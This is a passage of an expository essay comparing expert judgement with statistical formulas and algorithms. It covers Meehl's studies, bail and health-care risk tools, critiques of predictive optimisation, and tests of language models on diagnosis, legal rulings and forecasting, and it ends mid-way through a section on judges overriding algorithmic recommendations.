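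Meehl found about 20 such studies, and many more followed. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 of them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies. The 136 studies covered health and human behaviour, from medical diagnosis to job success, and contained 617 comparisons. The meta-analysis excluded studies that tested the expert and the formula on different people, since one might have had easier cases. It included studies that gave one side extra information, as long as that side also had everything the other had. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula, and the formula never had more than the experts.

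On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The researchers counted a study as a clear win for one side if the median difference in it was at least roughly the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time. Grove and Meehl report that, by this count, formulas won clearly in 64 studies (47%), experts won in 8 (6%), and the other 64 (47%) were close. The abstract of the meta-analysis gives ranges because the shares depend on the analysis. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and experts in 6% to 16%, so the count of 64 to 8 is at the end of the range that most favours formulas. Recht's figures of 46% for formulas, 48% for ties and 6% for experts would match this count if one formula win were moved to the ties, though he gives the required gap as about five percentage points, which is too small.

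The eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a field in which experts reliably beat formulas, but found none. More experience and longer training made almost no difference to how experts compared with formulas. Experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview.

A second meta-analysis, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, drew on 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. In the strictest sample, of 48 results, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. Recht reports that statistical methods did better in 52% of these results, practitioners did better in 10%, and the two were about equal in 38%. For predictions of violent or criminal behaviour, the statistical advantage was 17%, according to Palo Alto University.

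That last figure needs some caution. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, a review of earlier reviews, found that two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before, and that 89% had serious flaws. Many used legal or administrative decisions in place of actual predictions. But a parole board may refuse to release a man because his crime was terrible, even if it considers him safe, so its refusal should not count as a wrong prediction.

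A related problem in comparing yes-or-no diagnoses is that doctors and rules may use different thresholds. A doctor who fears missing a heart attack will diagnose more of them, so she misses fewer but raises more false alarms than a rule with a higher threshold. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that differences between doctors and diagnostic rules probably come from their thresholds. In that case, whether the doctor or the rule is better depends on how bad each kind of error is.

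In almost half of Grove's studies, formulas and experts predicted about equally well. Grove and Meehl argue that ties should count for the formula because it usually costs less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But they also give an example in which the clinician cost less. A commercial computer report on a personality test cost about 30 dollars, while a clinician earning 30 dollars an hour usually needed 10 to 40 minutes to interpret the same test, which comes to 5 to 20 dollars.

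### Consistency and weights

Lewis Goldberg's formulas, which predicted better than nearly all of the 29 clinicians they imitated, suggest why formulas do so well. Each formula contained only the clinician's own habits of judgement, so its advantage can't have come from extra knowledge. It must have come from leaving out something that made the clinician's judgements less accurate.

What they left out was inconsistency. A clinician who sees the same test scores on two different days may reach two different conclusions, because she is tired or because the patient before was very ill. Variation of this kind, which has nothing to do with the case, is called noise. Suppose each judgement $j$ is the sum of a part $m$ that follows from the clinician's usual weights and a remainder $e$:

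$$j = m + e.$$

The formula keeps $m$ and drops $e$. If $e$ has no connection with what happens to the patient, then

$$\text{corr}(j, y) = \text{corr}(m, y) \times \text{corr}(m, j),$$

where $y$ is the outcome and "corr" is the correlation, a measure of how closely two things vary together, with 1 as the maximum. If the formula has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and 0.8 with the clinician's judgements, the clinician's own correlation with the outcome is only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The less consistent she is, the more she gains from being replaced by her own formula.

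This works only if the remainder, $e$, is only noise. If $e$ also contains things that the clinician rightly noticed and the formula missed, dropping it discards them too. Goldberg's results suggest that $e$ contained little of value for his task. A meta-analysis by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann pooled studies of such models of judges and found that the models appear even more successful after correction for measurement error.

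An expert may also give the facts the wrong weights, but this matters less than one might expect. In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes drew attention to formulas that give every fact the same weight. An analyst puts the facts on a common scale, so that a higher number always favours the same prediction, and adds them up. Burgess's points score was an earlier example. Grove and Meehl cite a large body of work showing that equal weights do remarkably well, as do randomly scrambled weights.

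For example, suppose the ideal formula for predicting grades gives a test score ($x_1$) twice the weight of school marks ($x_2$). Suppose also that the two measures are on the same scale and have a correlation of 0.5. The ideal total, $2x_1 + x_2$, and the equal-weight total, $x_1 + x_2$, then have a correlation of $4.5/\sqrt{7 \times 3}$, or about 0.98. They would rank nearly all students the same way, because a student who does well on one measure tends to do well on the other. Even if the two measures were uncorrelated, the correlation between the totals would be about 0.95.

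Equal weights also avoid overfitting. Weights estimated from a small sample will partly reflect chance patterns in it, and may do badly elsewhere. Grove and Meehl note that when the best weights differ between two clinics, equal weights usually do better than weights carried over from one clinic to the other. With enough data, however, estimating the weights is worthwhile. In the meta-analysis, formulas with fitted weights gave the best results, ahead of simple sums.

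To build an equal-weight formula, someone has to know which facts matter and in which direction, and experts can often say that much. They struggle to put into words how much each fact counts and how the facts combine into patterns. This tacit knowledge seems to have added little in these prediction tasks. Grove and Meehl also compared ordinary formulas with formulas that allow one fact to change the meaning of another, as experts often claim to do. Excluding one very large study by Goldberg, accounting for such patterns increased the formulas' advantage over experts by only about two percentage points.

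Some people find this hard to reconcile with the evidence that everyday judgement works well. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) compares the results with research on simple rules of thumb, which seem to serve people well under natural conditions. Possibilities it considers include that the comparisons may not reproduce those conditions, and that clinicians may do about as well as anyone can with limited time, limited information and a brain that is poor at arithmetic. The second explanation would be a good defence of clinicians, but it would not be a reason for them to keep doing the calculation mentally once a computer is available.

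### Why the group's rate is the best forecast

Recht uses a short piece of mathematics from decision theory to argue that the result is unsurprising, because it follows from how Meehl set up the comparison.

Take a large number of people, $N$ in all, and sort them into groups so that everyone in a group has exactly the same recorded data. Call a typical group $x$. It contains $n_x$ people, and a fraction $q_x$ of them turn out to have the outcome in question. Since a forecaster who uses only these data cannot tell the members of a group apart, she must give them all the same forecast, $p_x$. Now choose any rule for scoring a forecast, and write $S(p, 1)$ for the penalty if the outcome happens and $S(p, 0)$ for the penalty if it does not. The average penalty is

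$$S_{\text{avg}} = \sum_x \frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,S(p_x, 1) + (1 - q_x)\,S(p_x, 0)\Big].$$

The forecast for one group doesn't affect the penalty for another, so the forecaster can choose the best $p_x$ for each group separately. That choice depends only on the group's rate and the scoring rule, not on other details about individuals in the group.

A common scoring rule is squared error, also called the Brier score. The penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not. A little algebra turns the expression in brackets into

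$$q_x(1 - q_x) + (p_x - q_x)^2.$$

The forecaster cannot reduce $q_x(1 - q_x)$, the uncertainty that remains after she has used the data. She can make $(p_x - q_x)^2$ zero by forecasting the group's rate, so that rate is her best forecast.

Suppose 1,000 prisoners have identical records and 700 of them will complete their parole. A formula that gives each of them a 70% chance has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Suppose an expert feels that some are safer than others and gives half of them 90% and half 50%, but her feelings are unrelated to who succeeds. Her forecasts still average 70%, which is correct for the group, but the noise in them adds 0.04 to her average squared error, raising it to 0.25.

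Suppose instead that the men to whom she gives 90% succeed 90% of the time, and the others 50% of the time. Her average penalty is then 0.17, which is lower than the formula's because she has used information that is not in the records to split one group into two.

Most real experts would be somewhere in between. If she sorts the men correctly with probability $t$, each man she puts in the wrong half adds 0.16 to the expected penalty, so her average is $0.17 + 0.16(1 - t)$. She beats the formula only if $t$ is above 0.75. An expert who sorts 70% of the men correctly has real insight, but she scores 0.218, worse than the formula, because she trusts that insight too much. If she said 78% and 62%, the true rates for the two groups as she has sorted them, instead of 90% and 50%, she would score about 0.204 and beat the formula. This may partly explain why experts in the meta-analysis gained so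 little from extra information, and why they did relatively worse when it included interviews.

The argument also holds if the score is the share of correct yes-or-no predictions instead of squared error. The best policy for these prisoners is then to predict success for all of them, which is right 70% of the time. A forecaster who knows the rate and predicts success for a random 70% of them is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

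### The broken leg

Meehl knew that experts sometimes notice facts that a formula leaves out. In his best-known example, a table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance that he will go near zero, while the table still gives 90%.

A statistical rule can take the professor's broken leg into account once somebody has recorded it, and Meehl's conditions allow the statistician to use everything the expert knows. But many other rare events could keep the professor from the cinema on a Friday, such as flu, his daughter's wedding or heavy snow. Nobody can list them all in advance, and past records contain few examples of each. A person can see at once how a broken leg affects a trip to the cinema, even without having seen an earlier case.

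Meehl accepted this, but replied that we can still count how often the expert is right when she calls a case exceptional. Suppose forecasts are scored by squared error, and she lowers hers to zero whenever she thinks Glotz can't go. If she is right, she avoids the penalty of 0.81 that the table's 90% forecast receives when he stays at home. If she is wrong, Glotz still goes nine times in ten, and her expected penalty is 0.81 higher than the table's. She therefore improves on the table only if more than half of her exceptions are genuine.

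With a leg in plaster this is easy. It is harder when a psychiatrist feels that a patient is "different" because of how he spoke in an interview. Most experts in the studies had extra information of some sort, so they had chances to spot broken legs, and they still seldom did better than the formula. Either real exceptions were rare in those tasks or the experts saw too many that were not there. (Some studies have since measured what judges gain from facts that the algorithm doesn't have.)

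An expert who believes she is better than most may still predict less accurately than a formula. Grove and Meehl imagine 20 studies with five clinicians in each, in which only one or two of the hundred clinicians beat the formula. She might be one of them, but without a record of her own predictions she has no reason to think so.

### Whether scoring by averages decides the contest

Recht calls Meehl's contest "a rigged game". He argues that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition", because once everyone agrees to judge forecasters by their average success, the best forecast is a statistical one.

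The derivation shows only that no forecaster limited to the recorded data can beat someone who knows every group's true rate, and nobody knows those rates in advance. With 21 yes-or-no factors there are over two million combinations, and Burgess had records on only 3,000 men. Most of his groups would have been empty, so he could not look up their rates and had to assume that adding up points would predict well enough. That assumption might have been poor. An expert with the same data could have had a better sense of how the factors combine, and the studies could have found that experts predicted better.

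An expert with extra information can still beat the formula when predictions are scored by averages, as the one who scored 0.17 did. So Recht's argument explains only why an expert without extra information can at best match an ideal formula. The experiments showed that actual formulas, including crude ones, usually match or beat actual experts.

Formulas can also fail when the future stops resembling the past. Recht warns that people and their circumstances change faster than institutions update their rules, and that medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. An expert might notice such a change, but she also learned from past cases, and if new cases are completely unlike them, she has no basis for a prediction either.

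Recht also objects that averages leave out the individual case, which is what a person affected by a decision cares about. The psychologist Gordon Allport made a similar point in 1942. He wrote that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from that group has an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, he will either offend again or not, and someone who knew all the causes in his life could say which.

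But nobody knows all the causes. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied in 1952 that if every patient were truly unique, the clinician would be as helpless as the statistician, because she too relies on what happened to earlier patients. Grove and Meehl imagine a physician who recommends an operation but, when asked how often it succeeds, answers that statistics don't matter because the patient is unique. No sensible patient would accept this. They also imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. There is no average for him to care about, but he would be foolish to think the choice makes no difference.

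Grove and Meehl acknowledge a real difficulty behind the objection. Each person belongs to many groups, and their rates differ. The 23-year-old from the bail hearing is a burglary defendant, a young man, and someone who missed a court date. These groups may have different rates of offending, all of them correct, so someone has to decide which to use. A narrower group resembles him more closely but contains fewer past cases, so its rate is less certain. An expert who compares him with defendants she remembers faces the same choice, usually without noticing it.

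Anyone who rejects average success as the standard has to propose and defend another. If some errors are worse than others, the scoring rule can give those a larger penalty, and Recht's derivation still works. Judging forecasters by their worst possible error in any single case would rank a useless forecaster who says 50% about everyone above one who correctly says 70%, because the first never has a penalty above 0.25 while the second risks 0.49 each time. Judging experts by how convincing their reasons sound is no safer, since people can give detailed and confident reasons for choices they never made.

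Recht is more convincing when he says that doctors and judges consider benefits that the score does not include. A judge may accept the formula's estimate that a defendant has a 40% risk of offending and still release him because his daughter would otherwise go into care. The judge's forecast is no better than the formula's, and a count of correct forecasts would not show whether she made the right decision.

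## What changes when the domain is complicated

Many important decisions don't meet the conditions of Meehl's contest between experts and formulas, and they can depart from them in six ways.

In a complicated domain, the outcome may be visible only for some cases, since a court never learns whether a defendant it jailed would have returned for trial. The decision may serve several goals at once, as a criminal sentence does. The records may contain only a proxy for what people care about, so that a model predicts arrests, for example, instead of crimes. People may change their behaviour in response to the rule. Conditions may drift, so that old cases become a poor guide to new ones. The right answer may also not be on a fixed list, because nobody can list every possible diagnosis in advance.

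An outsider can check for all six features without looking inside a model. She can ask whose outcomes are recorded, which aims the law sets, what the model predicts, whether people can change the facts it uses, when and where the data come from, and whether anyone could list the possible answers. The more of these features a domain has, the more complicated it is. Bail decisions have only a few possible answers, but they have most of the other features.

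### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

Kleinberg and colleagues studied 758,027 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had to decide about release. They set about 203,000 aside for a final check, trained their model on four-fifths of the rest and tested it on the remaining fifth. The model used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. It predicted only whether he would miss a court date, because New York law told judges to consider only the risk of flight. (The paper calls a missed date a "crime" in its New York results, which makes some of its figures sound more alarming than they are.)

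The judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The model predicted a 62.6% chance of missing court for the 1% of defendants it ranked as riskiest. Judges released almost half of this group, and 56.3% of those they released missed court.

The researchers could not repeat this check for everyone, because they had no outcomes for people in jail. They call this the selective-labels problem, and illustrate it with gang tattoos that a judge can see but the data do not record. Suppose 100 young men have identical records and 40 of them have such tattoos. The judge jails those 40 and releases the other 60, of whom 6 miss court. A model trained on these outcomes will estimate a 10% risk for every man with that record. But if 24 of the jailed men would also have missed court, the true rate is 30%, and releasing all 100 based on the model's estimate would lead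 to 30 missed court dates instead of 6.

According to Kleinberg and colleagues, the early studies comparing experts with formulas largely ignored this problem, so it is hard to judge how robust those studies' results are.

Differences between judges offered a partial solution. Within a given courthouse, month and weekday, cases went to whichever judge was working, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of their defendants. The next fifth had a release rate 6.6 percentage points lower and 9.9% fewer missed court dates.

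The researchers started with the defendants whom the lenient judges had released and used the model to choose more of them to jail, riskiest first, until the release rate had fallen by 6.6 percentage points, as it had under the stricter judges. The outcomes were known because the lenient judges had released all of these defendants. Missed court dates fell by 20.1%, about twice the reduction that the stricter judges achieved. To match those judges' 9.9%, the model had to lower the release rate by only 2.8 points. All the extra defendants whom the stricter judges jailed could have come from the riskiest 12%, but only a third did.

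This comparison assumes that the lenient judges were not unusually good at spotting danger signs missing from the data. If they had been, the people they released would have been safer than people with similar records whom other judges released. The researchers tested this by training a model only on the lenient judges' releases, and it predicted the outcomes of the stricter judges' releases well.

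To estimate what would happen if the model made every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to simulate releasing people whom judges had jailed. They assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. In the published version of their paper, they report that the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed court dates.

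The tattoo problem could affect these larger figures, so the researchers also calculated a worst case, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges was certain to miss court. The model kept 58% of its reduction in missed dates and 44% of its reduction in jailing, which works out at either about 14% fewer missed dates or 19% less jailing. The gains hold up this well because most of them came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and the outcomes for those people are on record.

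The researchers trained a second model to predict what judges would do instead of what defendants would do. They again started with the defendants released by lenient judges, and simulated jailing those whom the model rated most likely to be jailed. For the same 6.6-point increase in jailing, missed court dates fell by 13.4% with the model, compared with 9.9% with the real judges. This resembles Goldberg's result with clinicians and suggests that what judges noticed in the courtroom, such as a defendant's manner, made their decisions worse on average, although individual judges may sometimes have noticed something useful.

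Much of the improvement did not require an opaque model. Logistic regression, a standard formula with one weight for each fact, also did better than the judges. The more complex model's gain was 25% larger than logistic regression's.

### What the simulation leaves out

The study simulated a policy that no court had tried. It assumed that judges would follow the model every time, and it reduced their options to jail or release, although New York judges could also set an amount of bail.

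Judges may also have had aims besides preventing missed court dates, and the researchers checked several. Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would also have reduced rearrests by 11.1% and rearrests for violent crime by 15%. The share of people in jail who were Black or Hispanic would have risen slightly, from 88.9% to 90.1%. When the researchers required that share to be no higher than the share among all defendants, the model would still have reduced missed dates by 23.0%.

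Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on defendants' jobs or families, so they could not check whether judges had released some risky defendants out of concern for their children. As indirect evidence, they cite a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges changed their decisions to fit the guidelines, which Kleinberg and colleagues take as a sign that the judges had not been pursuing their own aims as well as they could. But a judge may follow a guideline because it is official, even if it ignores something she cares about.

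The simulation also counts the people in jail but leaves out the effects of detention, which the paper notes makes a finding of guilt more likely and harms later employment. The law was concerned with flight, and a missed court date is only a proxy for it. The data record a man who confused two dates in the same way as one who left the state.

Drift seems to have been a smaller problem, at least over a short period. A model trained on cases up to 2012 did as well or better on cases from early 2013. The researchers also repeated the study with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large counties across the United States. They estimated that a model predicting both missed court dates and rearrests could reduce these by 18.8% at the same jailing rate. But they could not use differences in leniency between judges to check this result, because the dataset did not include the judges' identities.

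### Health spending in place of health need

Choosing the wrong proxy can do more damage than predicting inaccurately. Many American health systems use algorithms to identify patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm that predicted each patient's future health costs as a proxy for need. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting this difference would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

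*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the model predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients.

Suppose two patients each need $10,000 worth of treatment next year. One gets all of it, but the other cannot easily reach a clinic and gets only $6,000 worth. If the programme accepts everyone whose forecast spending is above $8,000, it will turn away the second patient even when the forecast is exactly right.

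*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional evaluation would have missed this problem and approved the model, because cost would have counted as a reliable, well-measured quantity. Adding more facts about each patient would not necessarily have helped either. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to examine how the choice of facts affects who gets help. For example, a long journey to hospital may reduce a patient's spending without making the patient healthier. Including journey length in the model would then improve its forecast of cost but worsen its forecast of need.

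Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault because they knew what the model predicted and had a second measure of illness to compare with its scores. They did not need to follow its calculations. A correct explanation of one patient's low score would have listed the facts that pointed to low spending, and a doctor might have found that explanation sensible.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the evidence came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. But the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer and the researchers worked on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which removed most of the bias by one measure. The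 new target is still a proxy for health, because patients who never see a doctor have fewer of their conditions diagnosed.

### Why tools that could work often don't

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, describe the record of algorithms in American criminal justice as disappointing. One review of 19 risk tools used in prisons and probation rated their predictive validity "moderate at best". Some courts returned to their old patterns of decisions within a few years of adopting a tool. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who both worked on the New York bail study, argue that the tools failed because people built them badly.

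In their view, builders make two technical mistakes. They leave out some of the decision-maker's goals, and they ignore the fact that outcomes are missing for people whom earlier judges jailed. Builders also rarely study how judges will use the tool, especially when a judge should depart from its advice.

These mistakes persist because nobody has a strong reason to correct them. A public agency usually buys its tool from a vendor and can't tell whether it works. American regulators require trials before a company can sell a new medicine, but Ludwig and Mullainathan found no such requirement for algorithms. Vendors may also build tools that predict the wrong thing. An agency with limited places in a support programme needs to know who would benefit, but the tools often predict who is most likely to commit a crime.

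Ludwig and Mullainathan still think it is easier to repair an algorithm than a person. In the late 1970s, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between their predictions and actual reoffending was only about 0.2. The builder of a model with that record could adjust it, which nobody can go back and do with those judges.

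Suppose half the arrests of minority residents in a city are false, while every arrest of a white resident is justified. A model without data on race has to treat each arrest as equally informative. With that data, it could learn to give less weight to arrests of minority residents. American discrimination law may forbid this, because it was written with human decision-makers in mind.

The economists also helped build a new release tool that New York City adopted in November 2019. The old tool recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants, and the new one recommended it for 83.9% and 83.5%. Builders can therefore remove a disparity from a tool's recommendations if they set out to do so. These figures don't measure how well the tool worked in court, where the judges' own decisions brought back a three-point gap in favour of white defendants.

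### The case against deciding by prediction

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) raises seven objections to predictive optimisation and argues that redesigning a system cannot easily remove them. It defines predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The paper collects 47 examples from a review of 387 articles, reports and web pages, and examines eight closely, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child welfare.

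A fictional American state illustrates the idea. It replaces its minimum driving age with an algorithmic test of accident risk, and accidents fall at first. But the model gives better scores to teenagers from wealthy neighbourhoods, families move house to improve their scores, and parents can no longer plan for when their child will be allowed to drive. Teenagers who fail can appeal, but they don't know what to contest.

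A minimum driving age of 16 is also a prediction about accident risk. It is very crude, because it keeps careful 15-year-olds off the road and lets reckless 17-year-olds drive. People accept it partly because it applies to everyone and they know about it in advance. Those advantages have nothing to do with accuracy, so showing that a model is more accurate would not be enough to justify replacing the age limit.

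Several of the seven objections concern proxies, drift and people who game the rule. For instance, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail tool, was built on 1.5 million cases from about 300 places. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the original data, so thresholds based on that data lead courts there to detain too many people.

Another objection is that an accurate prediction may not be enough to decide what to do. Two students may be equally likely to drop out of college, one because she is moving to another city and the other because he is failing. Tutoring could help him but not her, yet both get the same score. Predictions can also depend on help that people already receive. One hospital model rated patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where better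 treatment reduced their risk. A hospital that treated them less because of their low scores would take away the care that had kept their risk low.

Wang and colleagues also doubt that anyone can predict people's lives well. COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A formula that used two facts did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. The software company Epic claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but an independent study of the tool in use found a score of 0.63.

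Another objection is that goals can conflict. A court may want risk scores to mean the same thing for two groups, and also want harmless people in both groups to have the same chance of being labelled dangerous. Suppose everyone gets a score of either 60% or 20%, and the scores are correct. In a group of 100 people with 50 high scores, 60 people are harmless, and 20 of them (33%) have a high score. In a group of 100 with 20 high scores, 72 are harmless, and 8 of them (11%) have a high score. A given score means the same thing in both groups, but a harmless person in the first group is three times as likely to be labelled dangerous. When the groups have different rates of offending, neither a model nor a judge can meet both goals unless the forecasts are perfect.

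Wang and colleagues concluded in an early draft of their paper that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the published version, they write that the problems cause predictive optimisation to "fail on its own terms". They want developers to be required to show that a tool is not harmful before anyone uses it.

### Replies, and some common ground

Defenders of prediction can answer the objection about accuracy by asking how well the alternative predicts. The New York bail model scored about 0.71 on the scale used for the sepsis tool, which is far from perfect. It would still have improved on the judges' decisions, because the judges had ranked defendants even less accurately. If the judges had ranked them perfectly, even a model with a much higher score would have added nothing. A tool's score alone is therefore not enough reason to adopt or reject it.

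Many of the other objections also apply to judges. A judge learns from the same arrests, her experience goes out of date, and she sees even fewer outcomes than the researchers did. If evidence is required only for the new tool, the old method stays in place untested. But a flawed tool can repeat the same error in hundreds of places at once, which is a reason to require evidence before using it.

The claim that redesign can't solve these problems is too strong for at least one of the eight examples, the health-cost algorithm. Changing its target removed much of its bias, but only after outside researchers got access to the data and looked for the problem.

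The two sides disagree most directly about how often a prediction is enough to make a decision. In 2015 Jon Kleinberg and others gave the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it does not affect the weather, so a forecast of rain is enough. They argued that many policy decisions are like this. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not found a single real example.

Bail decisions are close to a pure prediction problem if the only choices are jail and release. A defendant in jail can't miss his trial, so the effect of jail on flight is known and only his risk of fleeing if released has to be predicted. But if a judge can also set bail or impose a curfew, she needs to know how each option would change his behaviour. Some research suggests that higher bail makes people more likely to reoffend, and a forecast based on past decisions does not reveal that effect.

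Kleinberg and one of the critics, Solon Barocas, later worked on this question together in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu et al., 2023). The paper analyses a mathematical model in which a teacher or doctor has several possible actions and a limited budget for measuring what is wrong. Predicting the outcome could be the best use of that budget only if one action was decisive. Otherwise, it was better to measure a condition that the teacher or doctor could act on, such as whether a student was struggling with the material. This supports Kleinberg's view for decisions with one obvious remedy and the critics' view for most others.

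Even when there is only one remedy to offer, better prediction may be a poor investment. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) shows that if a programme would help most people but reaches few of them, adding places can do more good than choosing recipients more precisely. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a related model by Shirali and colleagues that compares choosing individuals with choosing whole units, such as neighbourhoods. In that model, choosing individuals did better only when the units were fairly equal and the budget was large.

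These results apply to decisions about who gets help. They don't carry over to decisions about whom to jail, because jailing more people is not an acceptable substitute for working out which ones are dangerous. When an action harms the person it is applied to, a good prediction is also valuable because it identifies people who should be left alone.

### Language models and answers that are not on a list

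Unlike a bail model, which can only return a probability, a language model can use a patient's notes to name a disease that nobody listed in advance. Researchers can therefore now test language models against experts on the open-ended questions that Meehl left to clinicians.

In medicine, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each test began with a short summary, and the doctor or AI system had to ask for further findings and tests, which a separate program supplied from the published case. A system built on OpenAI's o3 model reached the right diagnosis 80% of the time, while experienced generalist doctors averaged 20%. But the doctors weren't allowed to look anything up or consult a colleague, and the cases were unusual ones that had already been written up as puzzles with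 a known solution. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of how the system and doctors would compare in an ordinary clinic.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice in the 2025 version of *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. They gave a language model and two senior doctors the same written records of randomly chosen patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Other doctors scored the diagnoses without knowing which were the model's. With only the information available when the patient arrived, the model was right or very close in about two-thirds of cases, and the two doctors in about half. This is stronger evidence because the cases were real and unselected and both sides had the same information. However, the doctors worked from text, without seeing the patients.

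Legal decisions are harder to score because there is often no agreed right answer. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the language model GPT-4o an invented war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The model and the judges all received written case materials, which varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. Which of them decided better depends on whether a judge should apply the law as written or soften it in hard cases, and no measurement could settle that.

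Forecasts can be scored clearly, since anyone can wait and see what happens. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) asked people and language models for probabilities of future events, so neither could have seen the answers, and scored the forecasts by squared error. On 200 questions from 2024, the best model did worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Models have improved since then, so this result doesn't show a limit on what they can do.

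### Doing the task and taking over the role

A model that diagnoses better than a doctor from the same notes still does only part of the doctor's job. Someone first has to examine the patient, decide which complaints to write down, and notice if he is too embarrassed to mention one. A doctor also has to choose a treatment the patient will accept and change it if he gets worse. The tests measured only diagnosis, after people had completed the earlier steps.

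Choosing the outcome of an appeal from a prepared file is only part of a judge's job, just as diagnosis is only part of a doctor's. A judge also runs the hearing, decides which evidence to admit, and has the legal authority to make the order. Better answers from a model could still be a good reason to change how doctors and judges work, since a patient with the wrong diagnosis gains little from a thorough examination.

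Research has fewer fixed steps than either job. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports two case studies in which agents, which are language models that can carry out long tasks by running programs, worked on research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers judged the results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

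Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The judges had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which made them well informed but perhaps hard to please. Still, the agents could write and run the experiments without help, but the judges did not think the result was good research. Researchers have to judge the quality of their own work many times before anyone else sees it, with no list of correct answers to check against.

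## What happens when experts may override the algorithm

Courts and hospitals that use algorithms usually show the recommendation to a judge or doctor, who can follow it or override it by making a different decision. Ideally, the algorithm weighs the recorded facts consistently, while the expert catches its mistakes and adds private information, meaning facts that the algorithm doesn't have.

Letting experts override an algorithm improves accuracy only if their overrides are right more often than the recommendations they replace. Suppose an algorithm's yes-or-no recommendations are right 80% of the time and a judge overrides 18 out of every 100. If she chose those 18 at random, she would correct about 4 errors and introduce about 14, and accuracy would fall from 80% to 69%. To break even, she has to be right in 9 of the 18, although only one recommendation in five is wrong, so she could be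 better than chance at spotting errors and still lower accuracy. The same arithmetic applies to Meehl's broken-leg example.

The break-even point, like the threshold for detention, changes if some errors are worse than others. A court can't count a judge's errors to check whether she reaches it, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge may also override the tool because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which is a disagreement about values and doesn't show that she predicts badly.

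### Sixty-two judges and a points score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided both problems in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city used a points system to rate each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. The system recommended detention for defendants who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of the total. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall.

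To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Her effect on accuracy is

$$\Delta_j = M_j - A_j,$$

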